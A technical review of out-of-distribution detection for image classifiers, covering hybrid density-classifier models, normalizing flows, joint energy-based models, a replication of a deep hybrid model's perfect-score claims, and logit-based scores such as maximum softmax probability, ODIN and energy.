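p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

The product is attractive because it stays low for an improbable input even when the label is confident. An ideal classifier called the odd image a cat with probability 0.99, although the image's density among cat pictures was only 10⁻¹⁰. Its joint density with the label "cat" is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary cat picture.

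The density p(x) affects the product p(x)p(y|x) far more than p(y|x) does. With ten classes, going from certainty about the label to a uniform guess lowers log p(y|x) by only 2.3 nats, while log p(x) can differ by thousands of nats between images. It is therefore more useful to use the factors separately, with p(x) to decide whether to accept an input and p(y|x) to predict its label.

This arrangement goes back to Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Later hybrid models shared some or all of their parameters between the classifier and the density model. Those built from neural networks could usually only approximate p(x).

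### One invertible network for both terms

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, avoided the approximation by putting a classifier on top of a normalizing flow. A linear classifier uses the flow's output, z = f(x), as its features:

p(x, y) = p(y|f(x)) · p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

The product of the last two factors is the flow's exact density, p(x). A single pass gives both p(y|x) and p(x). Both depend on the flow's weights, so the labels help shape the density, and fitting the density helps shape the features the classifier uses.

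At test time, the model rejects any input whose density is below the lowest density in the training set, minus an optional margin. For a rejected input, it outputs the overall class frequencies instead of p(y|x). One very unusual training image can lower this threshold for all test inputs.

A hybrid model can also learn p(x) from inputs without labels. With 1,000 labelled MNIST digits, the error rate was 6.61%, and adding the remaining digits without labels reduced it to 0.99%. Nalisnick and colleagues also used two other techniques for unlabelled data, so the density term may account for only part of the improvement.

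The word "hybrid" also covers models that don't learn p(x). *HybridFlow* (2025) builds on this architecture but uses its flow to model p(y|x) and capture noise in the labels, so the flow doesn't measure how common an input is.

### Why the density term needs a small weight

Maximum likelihood would give log p(y|x) and log p(x) equal weight. But encoding an SVHN image takes about 2.4 bits for each of its 3,072 values, or 7,400 bits in all, while encoding its label takes at most 3.3 bits, the number needed with a uniform guess among ten classes. Reducing the bits for the image by 0.05% therefore improves the likelihood more than going from uniform guesses to perfect classification. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) uses this argument to explain why good generative models can be poor classifiers. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016)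 describes a related effect, in which giving a model the right label out of 1,000 barely changed its log-likelihood, although its pictures looked much better.

A network with unlimited capacity could maximize both terms at once. A real one has to use the same weights for both, so Nalisnick and colleagues maximized

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

with λ close to 1/D, where D is the number of values in an input. The table shows how λ affected their results, with densities in bits per dimension (lower means denser).

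| Training data | λ | Test error | Density of ID images | Density of OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 87.74 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 1.83 | 5.84 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22% | 1.26 | 6.13 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 1.25 | 6.17 |
| SVHN | 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 |

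The OOD images were letters (NotMNIST) for the MNIST models and CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN models. With λ = 0, the density was untrained and hardly separated the datasets. A very small λ was enough to separate MNIST from the letters with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising λ from 1/D to 10/D nearly doubled the error on MNIST and barely improved the density.

Nalisnick and colleagues also interpret a small λ as regularization. The volume term in log p(x) rewards stretching the space around training images, which makes the features sensitive to small changes in the input. A smaller λ weakens that reward.

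The OOD results are less impressive than they look. The predictive entropy on the letters was 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten classes, because the rejection rule assigns nearly uniform probabilities to whatever it rejects. Training on SVHN and detecting CIFAR-10 as OOD is easier than the reverse, and even a Glow trained without labels can do it. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may fail where flows give OOD inputs higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones.

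The hybrid model failed in the harder direction. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained their own version on CIFAR-10 for *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020), it gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. They also trained it on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested how well it could tell those classes from the other four. Its AUROC was 0.583, worse than the 0.677 from an ordinary classifier's softmax probability.

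### Is the weighted objective still a likelihood?

The objective is the log-likelihood of the joint model only when λ = 1. For any other λ, the exponential of the objective is p(y|x) p(x)^λ, which generally doesn't integrate to one. Because p(y|x) and p(x) are each normalized, the trained network still defines a valid joint density, but its weights are no longer the maximum-likelihood weights.

The choice of λ matters mainly when the model can't represent the true distribution exactly. In that case, training with λ = 1 finds the joint distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. Training with another λ minimizes a weighted sum of the errors in p(y|x) and p(x), and the practitioner has to choose the weight. If the model could represent the true distribution, any positive λ would lead to it with enough data, because the true distribution maximizes both terms.

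Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative*, criticized an equivalent objective, a mixture of the conditional and joint log-likelihoods:

α log p(y|x) + (1 − α) log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + (1 − α) log p(x)

This is the weighted objective with λ = 1 − α. They objected that nobody had derived it from a well-defined model. They followed Minka's argument in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training* (2005) that a model has only one correct likelihood, so changing the objective changes the model.

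Minka's alternative gives the two factors separate parameters, p(y|x, θ) p(x|θ′), and links them through a prior. If the prior makes θ and θ′ independent, the labels alone determine θ and the result is an ordinary classifier. If it forces them to be equal, the result is the original joint model. Bishop and Lasserre used a prior that penalizes the squared distance between θ and θ′. They tested it on two elongated clusters of 200 points each, with two labels per cluster and a model limited to round clusters. An intermediate penalty gave the best classification.

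This approach has a proper likelihood, but it requires two copies of the parameters and a penalty strength that still has to be tuned. The more serious problem for OOD detection is that ID data can show how λ affects accuracy and density, but not which λ best separates unseen OOD inputs from ID inputs.

### A joint density from the logits

An ordinary classifier can also define a joint density without a flow. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, interpreted each logit f_y(x) as an unnormalized value of log p(x, y):

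p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the density sum to one over all labels and integrate to one over all inputs. Summing over the labels gives p(x), and taking the logarithm gives

log p(x) = log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) − log Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_y′(x)), the usual softmax. The classifier's predictions are therefore unchanged, but the log-sum-exp of the logits now gives the log density of x, up to a constant. An input with logits of 5 and 1 has the same softmax probabilities as one with logits of 105 and 101, but their log-sum-exp values are about 5.02 and 105.02, so the second input has e¹⁰⁰ times the density of the first.

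Ordinary training doesn't make the log-sum-exp of the logits an unnormalized estimate of log p(x), because adding the same function of x to every logit leaves the classification loss unchanged. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the network on log p(y|x) + log p(x) and called it a joint energy-based model (JEM). Nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z for such a network, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect how inputs rank by p(x). The energy score uses the same log-sum-exp, but takes it from an ordinary classifier.

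The gradient of log p(x) doesn't require Z either. It is the gradient of the log-sum-exp at a training image minus the average of that gradient over images sampled from the model. So training raises the log-sum-exp on real images and lowers it on generated ones.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) generates an image by starting from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly adjusting the pixel values in the direction that raises the log-sum-exp, adding a little random noise each time. Grathwohl and colleagues used 20 steps per training update and kept 10,000 earlier samples as starting points. Each step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier.

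JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of the difference may come from training JEM without batch normalization, a common training aid. Removing only that from the standard network reduced its accuracy to 93.6%. Splitting the same joint likelihood into log p(x|y) + log p(y) gave an accuracy of only 30.1%, because the label probabilities then also depended on the unreliable sampler. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data.

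| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log p(x) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| JEM, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| JEM, largest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| JEM, gradient score | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary classifier, largest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

JEM's density detects out-of-distribution inputs much better than Glow's, but on SVHN and CIFAR-100 it does worse than the softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. JEM often labelled uniform noise confidently, while its density rejected all of it, which is the clearest case for having both a density and label probabilities. On images of a single colour, the density was at chance (0.51).

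The gradient score is the negative length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that a point with high density but little probability mass around it should have a steep gradient, but this is not true in general. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the gradient has length 0 at the origin and about 55 at a typical sample, so the origin would score as the most ordinary point. The score's good results with JEM therefore need another explanation.

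### Why JEM training is unstable

Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged and had to be restarted. The log-sum-exp of real and generated images must stay in roughly the same range for the network to learn from comparing them. Occasionally a stored sample had a far lower log-sum-exp than the rest, which produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than usual and made training diverge. Clipping the gradients or ignoring such samples either failed to solve the problem or hurt performance. Lower learning rates and more sampling steps helped but slowed training.

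The samples are also not true draws from the model. In correct SGLD, the size of the noise depends on the step size, and the steps shrink over time. At useful step sizes, the correct noise would be much larger than the gradient term, so Grathwohl and colleagues used much less noise. One symptom was that recently started samples almost always looked like frogs and old ones like cars, although a sample's age should not affect its content.

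*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes the instability to poor generated samples, which unbalance the contributions of real and generated images to the gradient. It proposes a way to rebalance them. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the original objective and changes the training procedure to make it faster and more stable. The problem remains open, and *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) tests another sampler. That sampler's theoretical guarantees assume noise that changes over time, so they don't apply to JEM's fixed noise. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that nearly all this work uses images.

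### Flows on a classifier's features

Flows are easier to train than JEM, and they don't have to model pixels. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenHybrid, an encoder turns each image into a vector h of 512 features. A classifier and a flow both take h as input, and all three parts train together. The flow's loss has a weight of 1, but that loss is measured in bits per dimension, so the density term again has a weight of roughly one over the number of dimensions.

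In the test with six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes, OpenHybrid's AUROC was 0.950 and the invertible hybrid's was 0.583. With all ten classes as in-distribution data, OpenHybrid's AUROC was 0.998 against SVHN and 0.951 against CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features suit a flow with a single Gaussian better than pixels do, but say they can't prove it.

Another experiment compared joint training with fitting the flow to a frozen, pretrained encoder. Joint training did better on CIFAR-10, with an F-score of 0.865 against 0.791 for the frozen encoder. The F-score combines missed and false detections at a fixed threshold, and both versions used the same threshold margin of 80 nats, which may have suited one better than the other. Reporting AUROC would have avoided this problem.

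Fitting the flow afterwards is practical because it works with any existing classifier. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) starts with a linear flow, which is equivalent to the Gaussian that Mahalanobis distance assumes. It adds nonlinear layers that initially do nothing, so training begins with the Gaussian and then improves the fit. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced the FPR95 from 43.3% to 22.5% on ImageNet images and from 61.6% to 29.6% on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

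A flow that fits the features better doesn't always detect OOD inputs better. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted a Glow flow to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.961 after one pass over the training data to 0.844 after about 1,000 passes. During training, the density rose for the SVHN features as well as the CIFAR-10 features. The AUROC began to fall long before the loss on held-out ID data got worse, so ordinary early stopping would not have prevented the decline.

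The densities may be rising partly because Cook and colleagues rescale every feature vector to length 1. All vectors, ID or OOD, then lie on a sphere, and a flow can raise the density of all of them by concentrating probability near it. This would not by itself reduce the AUROC, since both groups' densities could rise equally, but it does mean that much of the improvement in likelihood does not help distinguish ID from OOD vectors.

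They settled on a single training pass for all their experiments. The flow never trains on OOD data, but the evidence for stopping so early comes from OOD test results, so the method relies on OOD data somewhat more than they claim. The best stopping point also varied with the OOD dataset, the flow and the classifier.

With one pass, the method worked much better on far-OOD data than on subtler shifts. For a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, the method had an AUROC of 0.982 against textures, compared with 0.805 for maximum softmax probability. Against photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), its AUROC was 0.818, lower than the 0.884 for maximum softmax probability. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, the method's AUROC against textures tended to be higher when images of the same class had more similar features (a correlation of 0.72). This similarity was almost unrelated to the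 classifier's accuracy.

### What a density over features leaves out

When a flow models the features h, the product p(y|h) p(h) is a joint density of labels and features. Papers often write it incorrectly as p(x, y), and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge doing so.

If feature collapse gives the airplane from the first section exactly the same features as an ordinary cat, both get the same p(h), however accurate the flow is. A flow on x can at least in principle give the two images different densities, because an invertible map discards no information. In practice, feature flows work better because the encoder discards many of the local pixel correlations that dominate p(x). Whether it discards too much depends on what the classifier needed for its own classes; an encoder trained to separate cats from dogs, for example, may not represent wings.

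Joint training can also let the encoder raise the density term simply by shrinking the features. A flow on x has a volume term that penalizes shrinking, but OpenHybrid's loss has no such term for the encoder. If the encoder multiplies all 512 features by 0.1 and the flow adjusts, log p(h) rises by 512 × ln 10, or about 1,180 nats, although the features contain the same information. The classifier can compensate with larger weights in its last layer, so the label term may not prevent this. Taken alone, the density term favors an encoder that maps every image to nearly the same point. The label term opposes a complete collapse because the classes must remain distinguishable, but it does not keep unfamiliar images away from them. Cao and Zhang's deep hybrid model also trains a flow and a classifier on shared features, so it faces the same risk.

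## Did a deep hybrid model really detect every unfamiliar input?

In 2022, Cao and Zhang reported that their deep hybrid model separated CIFAR-10 images from both SVHN and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 1.000. No other method described so far came close on CIFAR-100. A later replication got good but imperfect results, and it showed how easily joint training can spoil a density over features.

As in OpenHybrid, a classifier and a normalizing flow share one vector of features, h, and train together. The features are the 640 outputs of a Wide ResNet-28-10, an image network with 28 layers. The density term has a weight of λ = 0.06 for images, and the flow's density is the OOD score. The main addition is spectral normalization, which is supposed to make p(h) a good approximation of the input density p(x).

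### From bounded stretching to equal densities

The network consists mostly of residual blocks, each of which outputs its input x plus a correction g(x). Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor β, with β below 1. If two inputs are 1 apart, the block's outputs are between 1 − β and 1 + β apart. After d blocks, the limits are (1 − β)ᵈ and (1 + β)ᵈ. Since the lower limit is above zero, such blocks can't map two different inputs to the same point.

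Spectral normalization limits β by rescaling the weights. A weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, or spectral norm. After each training step, the method estimates this norm, and if the estimate η exceeds a chosen limit c, it replaces W with cW/η. Activation functions such as ReLU don't increase distances, so β is then at most c.

If the network expands the volume of a small region around x by a factor V, the density there falls by the same factor, so p(h) = p(x)/V. V is the product of the stretches in every direction in which the data vary, so p(h) is close to p(x) if every stretch is close enough to 1. For ten blocks with β = 0.1 and data that vary in three dimensions, Cao and Zhang expect the two densities to agree to within a factor of about 1.14.

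The actual guarantee is much weaker. Ten such blocks can shrink a distance to 0.35 times its length or stretch it to 2.6 times, so in three dimensions V can be anywhere from 0.04 to 17. The *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection Supplementary Material* gets the figure of 1.14 from an informal proof that treats each block's stretch as an independent random number between 1/1.1 and 1.1 and averages their product. But a bound has to hold even where the stretching is greatest. Images also vary in far more than three dimensions. In 30 dimensions, a stretch of only 10% in each direction multiplies the volume by 17.

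The image experiments also fell outside the theory, because Cao and Zhang set c to 6. They explain that the usual estimate greatly overstates the spectral norm of convolutional layers, so a limit of 6 is stricter than it looks. That may be true, but they don't show that the real norms were below 1. If g's Lipschitz constant can reach 1, a block can learn g(x) = −x and map every input to zero. The network also averages its last activations over 64 image positions to obtain h, so two images with the same averages get the same features, however well the blocks preserve distances.

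Cao and Zhang did not want the network to preserve volume exactly, because it could then become a mere rotation of the pixel values, which would be useless for OOD detection. This creates a tension in their argument. The features are useful only if they change the distances between images, but p(h) stays close to p(x) only if those distances change very little.

### Published results

The table gives the AUROCs that Cao and Zhang reported for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random seeds.

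| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.923 | 0.868 |
| Classifier with spectral normalization | 0.956 | 0.872 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.980 | 0.921 |
| Classifier with flow, no spectral normalization | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Deep hybrid model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The model also scored 1.000 with CIFAR-100 as the training set, on three other image datasets, and on CLINC150, a collection of user requests in which the OOD examples fall outside the system's scope. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, the other methods got worse but the hybrid still scored 1.000. The hybrid took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long to train as a single network, compared with ten times for the ensemble.

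The figures without spectral normalization match, to three decimals, those Zhang and colleagues had published for OpenHybrid. Cao and Zhang describe this version as unstable, with some runs reaching 1.000 and others falling below 0.9. They say spectral normalization removes the instability.

### The replication

Cao and Zhang had not released their code, so Schlumbom (2024) rebuilt the model from their description for the thesis *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*. That description did not specify several choices, including which version of the features the flow receives, whether the flow transforms them first, and which optimizer trains it. The thesis led to a journal paper by Schlumbom and Frank (2025), *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

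Schlumbom tried many combinations, and the best one used different optimizers for the flow and the classifier, set c = 3, and divided each feature vector by its largest absolute entry. Without this or a similar normalization, OOD detection failed completely. The division discards the vector's length, so the flow models the normalized features and its output is not strictly a density over h.

The table compares the AUROC of the flow's density with that of the largest softmax probability from the same network.

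| Training data | OOD data | Flow density | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.623 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Four stink bug species | Two other species | 0.603 | 0.760 |

With CIFAR-10 as training data, the density beat the softmax probability but did slightly worse than Cao and Zhang's deep ensemble. Even this result may overstate the density's performance, because Schlumbom chose the settings mainly by AUROC against CIFAR-100. The density's advantage over the softmax probability also depends on the threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the density accepted 16% of CIFAR-100 images and rejected 16% of CIFAR-10 images, while the softmax probability got 17% of each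 wrong.

On the other datasets the advantage disappeared or reversed. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, a plot of its features showed the SVHN images well separated from the ID images, so the problem was probably in the flow rather than the feature extractor. Schlumbom suspects that a hundred small clusters are harder for a flow to model than ten large ones. The stink bug dataset tested a practical use, in which a classifier for species found in New Zealand should flag two potential invaders. The invaders look very similar to the known species, and the two groups' features overlapped heavily.

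The replication also casts doubt on the role of spectral normalization. Spectral-norm limits below 2 hurt both accuracy and OOD detection. With limits of 4 or more, the flow's log-determinant (its volume term) was about the same as without spectral normalization, so the published limit of 6 may have had no effect in this network. Cao and Zhang reported instability without spectral normalization, but Schlumbom did not see it.

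### Images that fit both datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Their classes are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but some images fit both datasets. Schlumbom found the same picture of a van in both test sets, labelled "car" in CIFAR-10 and "bus" in CIFAR-100. A detector that sees only the image must give both copies the same score, so it cannot rank every in-distribution image above every out-of-distribution image.

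But this one van has almost no effect on the AUROC. Each test set has 10,000 images, which makes 100 million pairs, so one tie lowers the best possible AUROC by 0.000000005, and the result would still round to 1.000.

Wider overlap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 matters more. The "truck" class in CIFAR-10 contains some pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100, although the creator of CIFAR-10 meant to exclude them. Schlumbom also cites Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), who found a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck" in the CIFAR-10 test set. Other pairs, such as some trucks and streetcars, are hard to tell apart at 32×32 pixels.

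A CIFAR-100 image that is indistinguishable from a typical CIFAR-10 image would outscore about half of the 10,000 ID images, which puts about 5,000 pairs in the wrong order. Ten such images would lower the AUROC by 0.0005, the point at which it no longer rounds to 1.000. Ten is few compared with the 100 pickup trucks and 100 buses in the CIFAR-100 test set. In Schlumbom's model, the five closest pairs of ID and OOD images were all vehicles, and in one of them a CIFAR-100 pickup truck had a slightly higher density than its CIFAR-10 neighbour.

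Schlumbom and Frank conclude that perfect detection is impossible on this benchmark. But overlap explains little of the replication's shortfall, since it would take about 1,900 such images to bring the AUROC down to 0.906. The argument also doesn't apply to SVHN, where a score of 1.000 is possible in principle.

### How joint training squeezes the features

The deep hybrid model has the same weakness as OpenHybrid. Its feature extractor can raise the density term by squeezing the features together, and only the label term counteracts this. Schlumbom and Frank call this an adversarial relationship between the classifier and the density estimator, and λ determines which one dominates.

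Schlumbom found a sharp threshold in short training runs of 40 passes over CIFAR-10.

| λ | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | Log-determinant of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003594 | 0.745 | 0.946 | 0.12 |
| 0.003672 | 0.500 | 0.549 | 1,113 |

Increasing λ by about 2% reduced detection to chance on CIFAR-100 and nearly to chance on SVHN. Schlumbom attributes this to the extractor squeezing the features together and the flow expanding them again to match its standard Gaussian. A log-determinant of 1,113 over 640 dimensions means an average expansion of about 5.7 times per dimension. Multiplied by λ, this log-determinant adds 4.1 nats to the training objective, although a lower Gaussian density offsets part of the gain. Going from a uniform guess to certainty about the label adds only 2.3 nats.

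The collapse is clearest at larger values of λ. At λ = 0.1, the feature values had a mean of 0.963 and a standard deviation of 0.064. If these are the normalized features, whose largest possible value is 1, then nearly every image had almost the same vector. Schlumbom saw a similar effect when a network had to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones in small synthetic images. The features of the two classes began to merge at λ = 1 but stayed apart at λ = 0.01, where the density detected diagonal stripes almost perfectly.

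Close to the threshold, the evidence for squeezing is weaker. The standard deviation of the feature values was larger in the failed run (0.184) than in the successful one (0.136). A flow that fits features with a standard deviation of 0.184 has to expand them by a factor of about 5.4 per dimension anyway, which gives a log-determinant of about 1,080. Much of the jump to 1,113 could therefore come from the flow starting to fit the scale of the features.

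The successful run is therefore the unusual one, since a log-determinant near zero means that its flow had hardly rescaled the features. Fully trained networks with c = 3 had the same problem. The flow's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.204, the same as the input features, when it should have been about 1. Multiplying every output by 4.9 would have raised the average log-density by roughly 700 nats. The flow therefore detected OOD images while fitting the ID features poorly. Cook and colleagues likewise found that a flow's OOD detection can get worse as its fit improves.

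With the published λ of 0.06, Schlumbom's model lost accuracy and had an AUROC of about 0.5. Different units might explain this. Cao and Zhang took most of their flow's training setup from OpenHybrid, which measures the flow's loss in bits per dimension. If they also used its units, their 0.06 would be about 0.00014 in Schlumbom's units, far below the threshold. But this wouldn't explain why Schlumbom didn't get the perfect scores, because Schlumbom also tried small values of λ and settled on 0.000375 for CIFAR-10.

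Choosing λ without OOD data is also difficult. Cao and Zhang recommend the largest value that doesn't reduce accuracy. In the replication, OOD detection collapsed at a smaller λ than accuracy did, so this rule could select a model that classifies well but can't detect OOD inputs. Schlumbom instead suggests watching for a sudden rise in the log-determinant, which needs only ID data.

### Does the density integrate to one?

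If p(h) were equal to p(x), integrating p(h) over the input space would give 1. Schlumbom tested this on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons in the plane, using a small residual network with two-dimensional features. The integral over the feature space was about 1, as it should be for any flow. Over the input space it was about 0.4, though this value varied widely with the settings and during training. The network had expanded areas by a factor of roughly 2.5 on average, and the score did not account for this expansion.

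The expansion was also uneven. Points in one half-moon had an average log-density of −3.06, compared with −2.45 in the other, which is a factor of 1.8 in density. An OOD detector with a single threshold would therefore flag more points from the first half-moon, even if the two were equally common and equally spread out.

A stricter limit on stretching (c = 0.2) brought the integral to 0.995 but lowered accuracy from 100% to 91%. On a harder dataset of five concentric rings, reducing c from 0.9 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 94% to 20%, which is chance level for five classes. An integral of 1 is also necessary but not sufficient for a correct density, because too much density in one place can cancel too little in another.

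These are favourable cases for the theory because the inputs and features have the same number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image, by contrast, has 3,072 values, while its feature vector has 640. Schlumbom cites an argument by Smith and colleagues (2021) that a network cannot preserve distances if it does not preserve dimension. Cao and Zhang would reply that images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so a network could in principle preserve distances among them. But OOD images may lie outside that part, and the argument does not show that the network would preserve distances there.

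Schlumbom also tried a less demanding remedy, a penalty on the difference between the highest and lowest average log-density of any class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the difference from 3.9 to 0.4 nats. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.974 to 0.986, but against CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.906 to 0.879. Evening out the density across the training classes apparently also raised it just outside them, where the most similar OOD images lie.

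### Keeping the features fixed

Cao and Zhang do not appear to have replied publicly to the replication, which doesn't show how they obtained their perfect scores. Until someone reproduces those scores, 0.974 and 0.906 are better estimates of the design's performance on CIFAR-10. These lower scores still support modeling features instead of pixels, since the Glow flows trained on CIFAR-10 pixels had an AUROC below 0.1 against SVHN.

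The simplest way to prevent the density term from squeezing the features is to train the classifier first and then keep its features fixed. Zisselman and Tamar's residual flow and Cook and colleagues' single-pass flow both work this way. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a pretrained network, and uses energy-based models to refine simpler density estimates such as a mixture of Gaussians. However, the features may still have collapsed during ordinary classifier training, and fixing them gives up any benefit of joint training.

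## What do scores computed from a classifier's logits measure?

Many practitioners skip the density model and compute an OOD score from their existing classifier's logits. Below, f_i is the logit of class i, f_max is the largest logit, and K is the number of classes.

### Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the classifier gives to its predicted class:

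max p(y|x) = exp(f_max) / Σ exp(f_i)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They did not trust the probability itself, because their MNIST classifier gave pure Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%. But the classifier usually gave real digits a higher top probability, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

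The score separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and a CIFAR-100 classifier's with an AUROC of 0.91. It did worse on subtler shifts. For a network that labelled parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The score also separated the CIFAR-10 classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.93. It is better suited to this use, because a probability over labels describes which label is likely to be right.

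Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a large set of classes such as ImageNet's contains many that look alike, and that a classifier splits the probability when it can't choose between two of them. Suppose a classifier of dogs, wolves, trucks and ships gives a picture of a dog the logits 10, 8, −4 and −4, and an unfamiliar picture the logits 7, 3, 3 and 3. The top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, so a score based on them would wrongly rank the dog as the less familiar picture.

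They therefore used the maximum logit itself, f_max, which is 10 for the dog and 7 for the other picture. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, this made almost no difference (an average AUROC of 0.902 instead of 0.901). For a network trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 against textures and from 0.79 to 0.83 against scenes. For a network trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, the average AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Against scenes from classes outside Places365, the hardest test, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

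### ODIN's temperature and input change

ODIN keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature T, which gives the score

S(x; T) = exp(f_max/T) / Σ exp(f_i/T)

With two classes, the temperature can't change how inputs rank, because the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. With more classes it can, as the dog example will show.

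The second step changes the input slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value must move to raise the score, and ODIN moves every value in that direction by the same small amount ε. This reverses a well-known way of fooling classifiers, which changes pixels slightly to lower the probability of the correct class. The final score is S(x̃; T), so ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image.

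Raising the score of every input helps only if ID inputs gain more. To first order,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images, even among images with the same softmax score. They give no reason why it must be, so the second step rests on an observed regularity.

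Liang, Li and Srikant chose both constants using OOD images. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on those images and tested on the rest. A user who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't tune the constants this way, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning dataset seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticizes the procedure for producing a separate ε for every OOD dataset, and replaces it with a search that needs only ID images.

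In the original experiments, ODIN lowered the FPR95 of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 34.7% to 4.3% when the OOD data were cropped ImageNet pictures. The improvement was smaller with a Wide ResNet, from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN barely helped a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested with the other 20 as OOD data (84.1% to 81.1%).

### The energy score

The energy score uses all the logits without normalizing them:

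E(x) = −T log Σ exp(f_i/T)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) recommends fixing the temperature at T = 1, so there is nothing to tune. The negative energy is then the log-sum-exp of the logits, which equals log p(x) up to a constant if the logits are read as a joint density, as Grathwohl and colleagues proposed. High energy is supposed to mean low density, and therefore an OOD input.

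Two inputs with logits (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) both have a top softmax probability of 0.9995, so no threshold on that probability can separate them. Their negative energies are about 10 and 3, and their maximum logits are 10 and 3, so the second input is much less familiar by either score.

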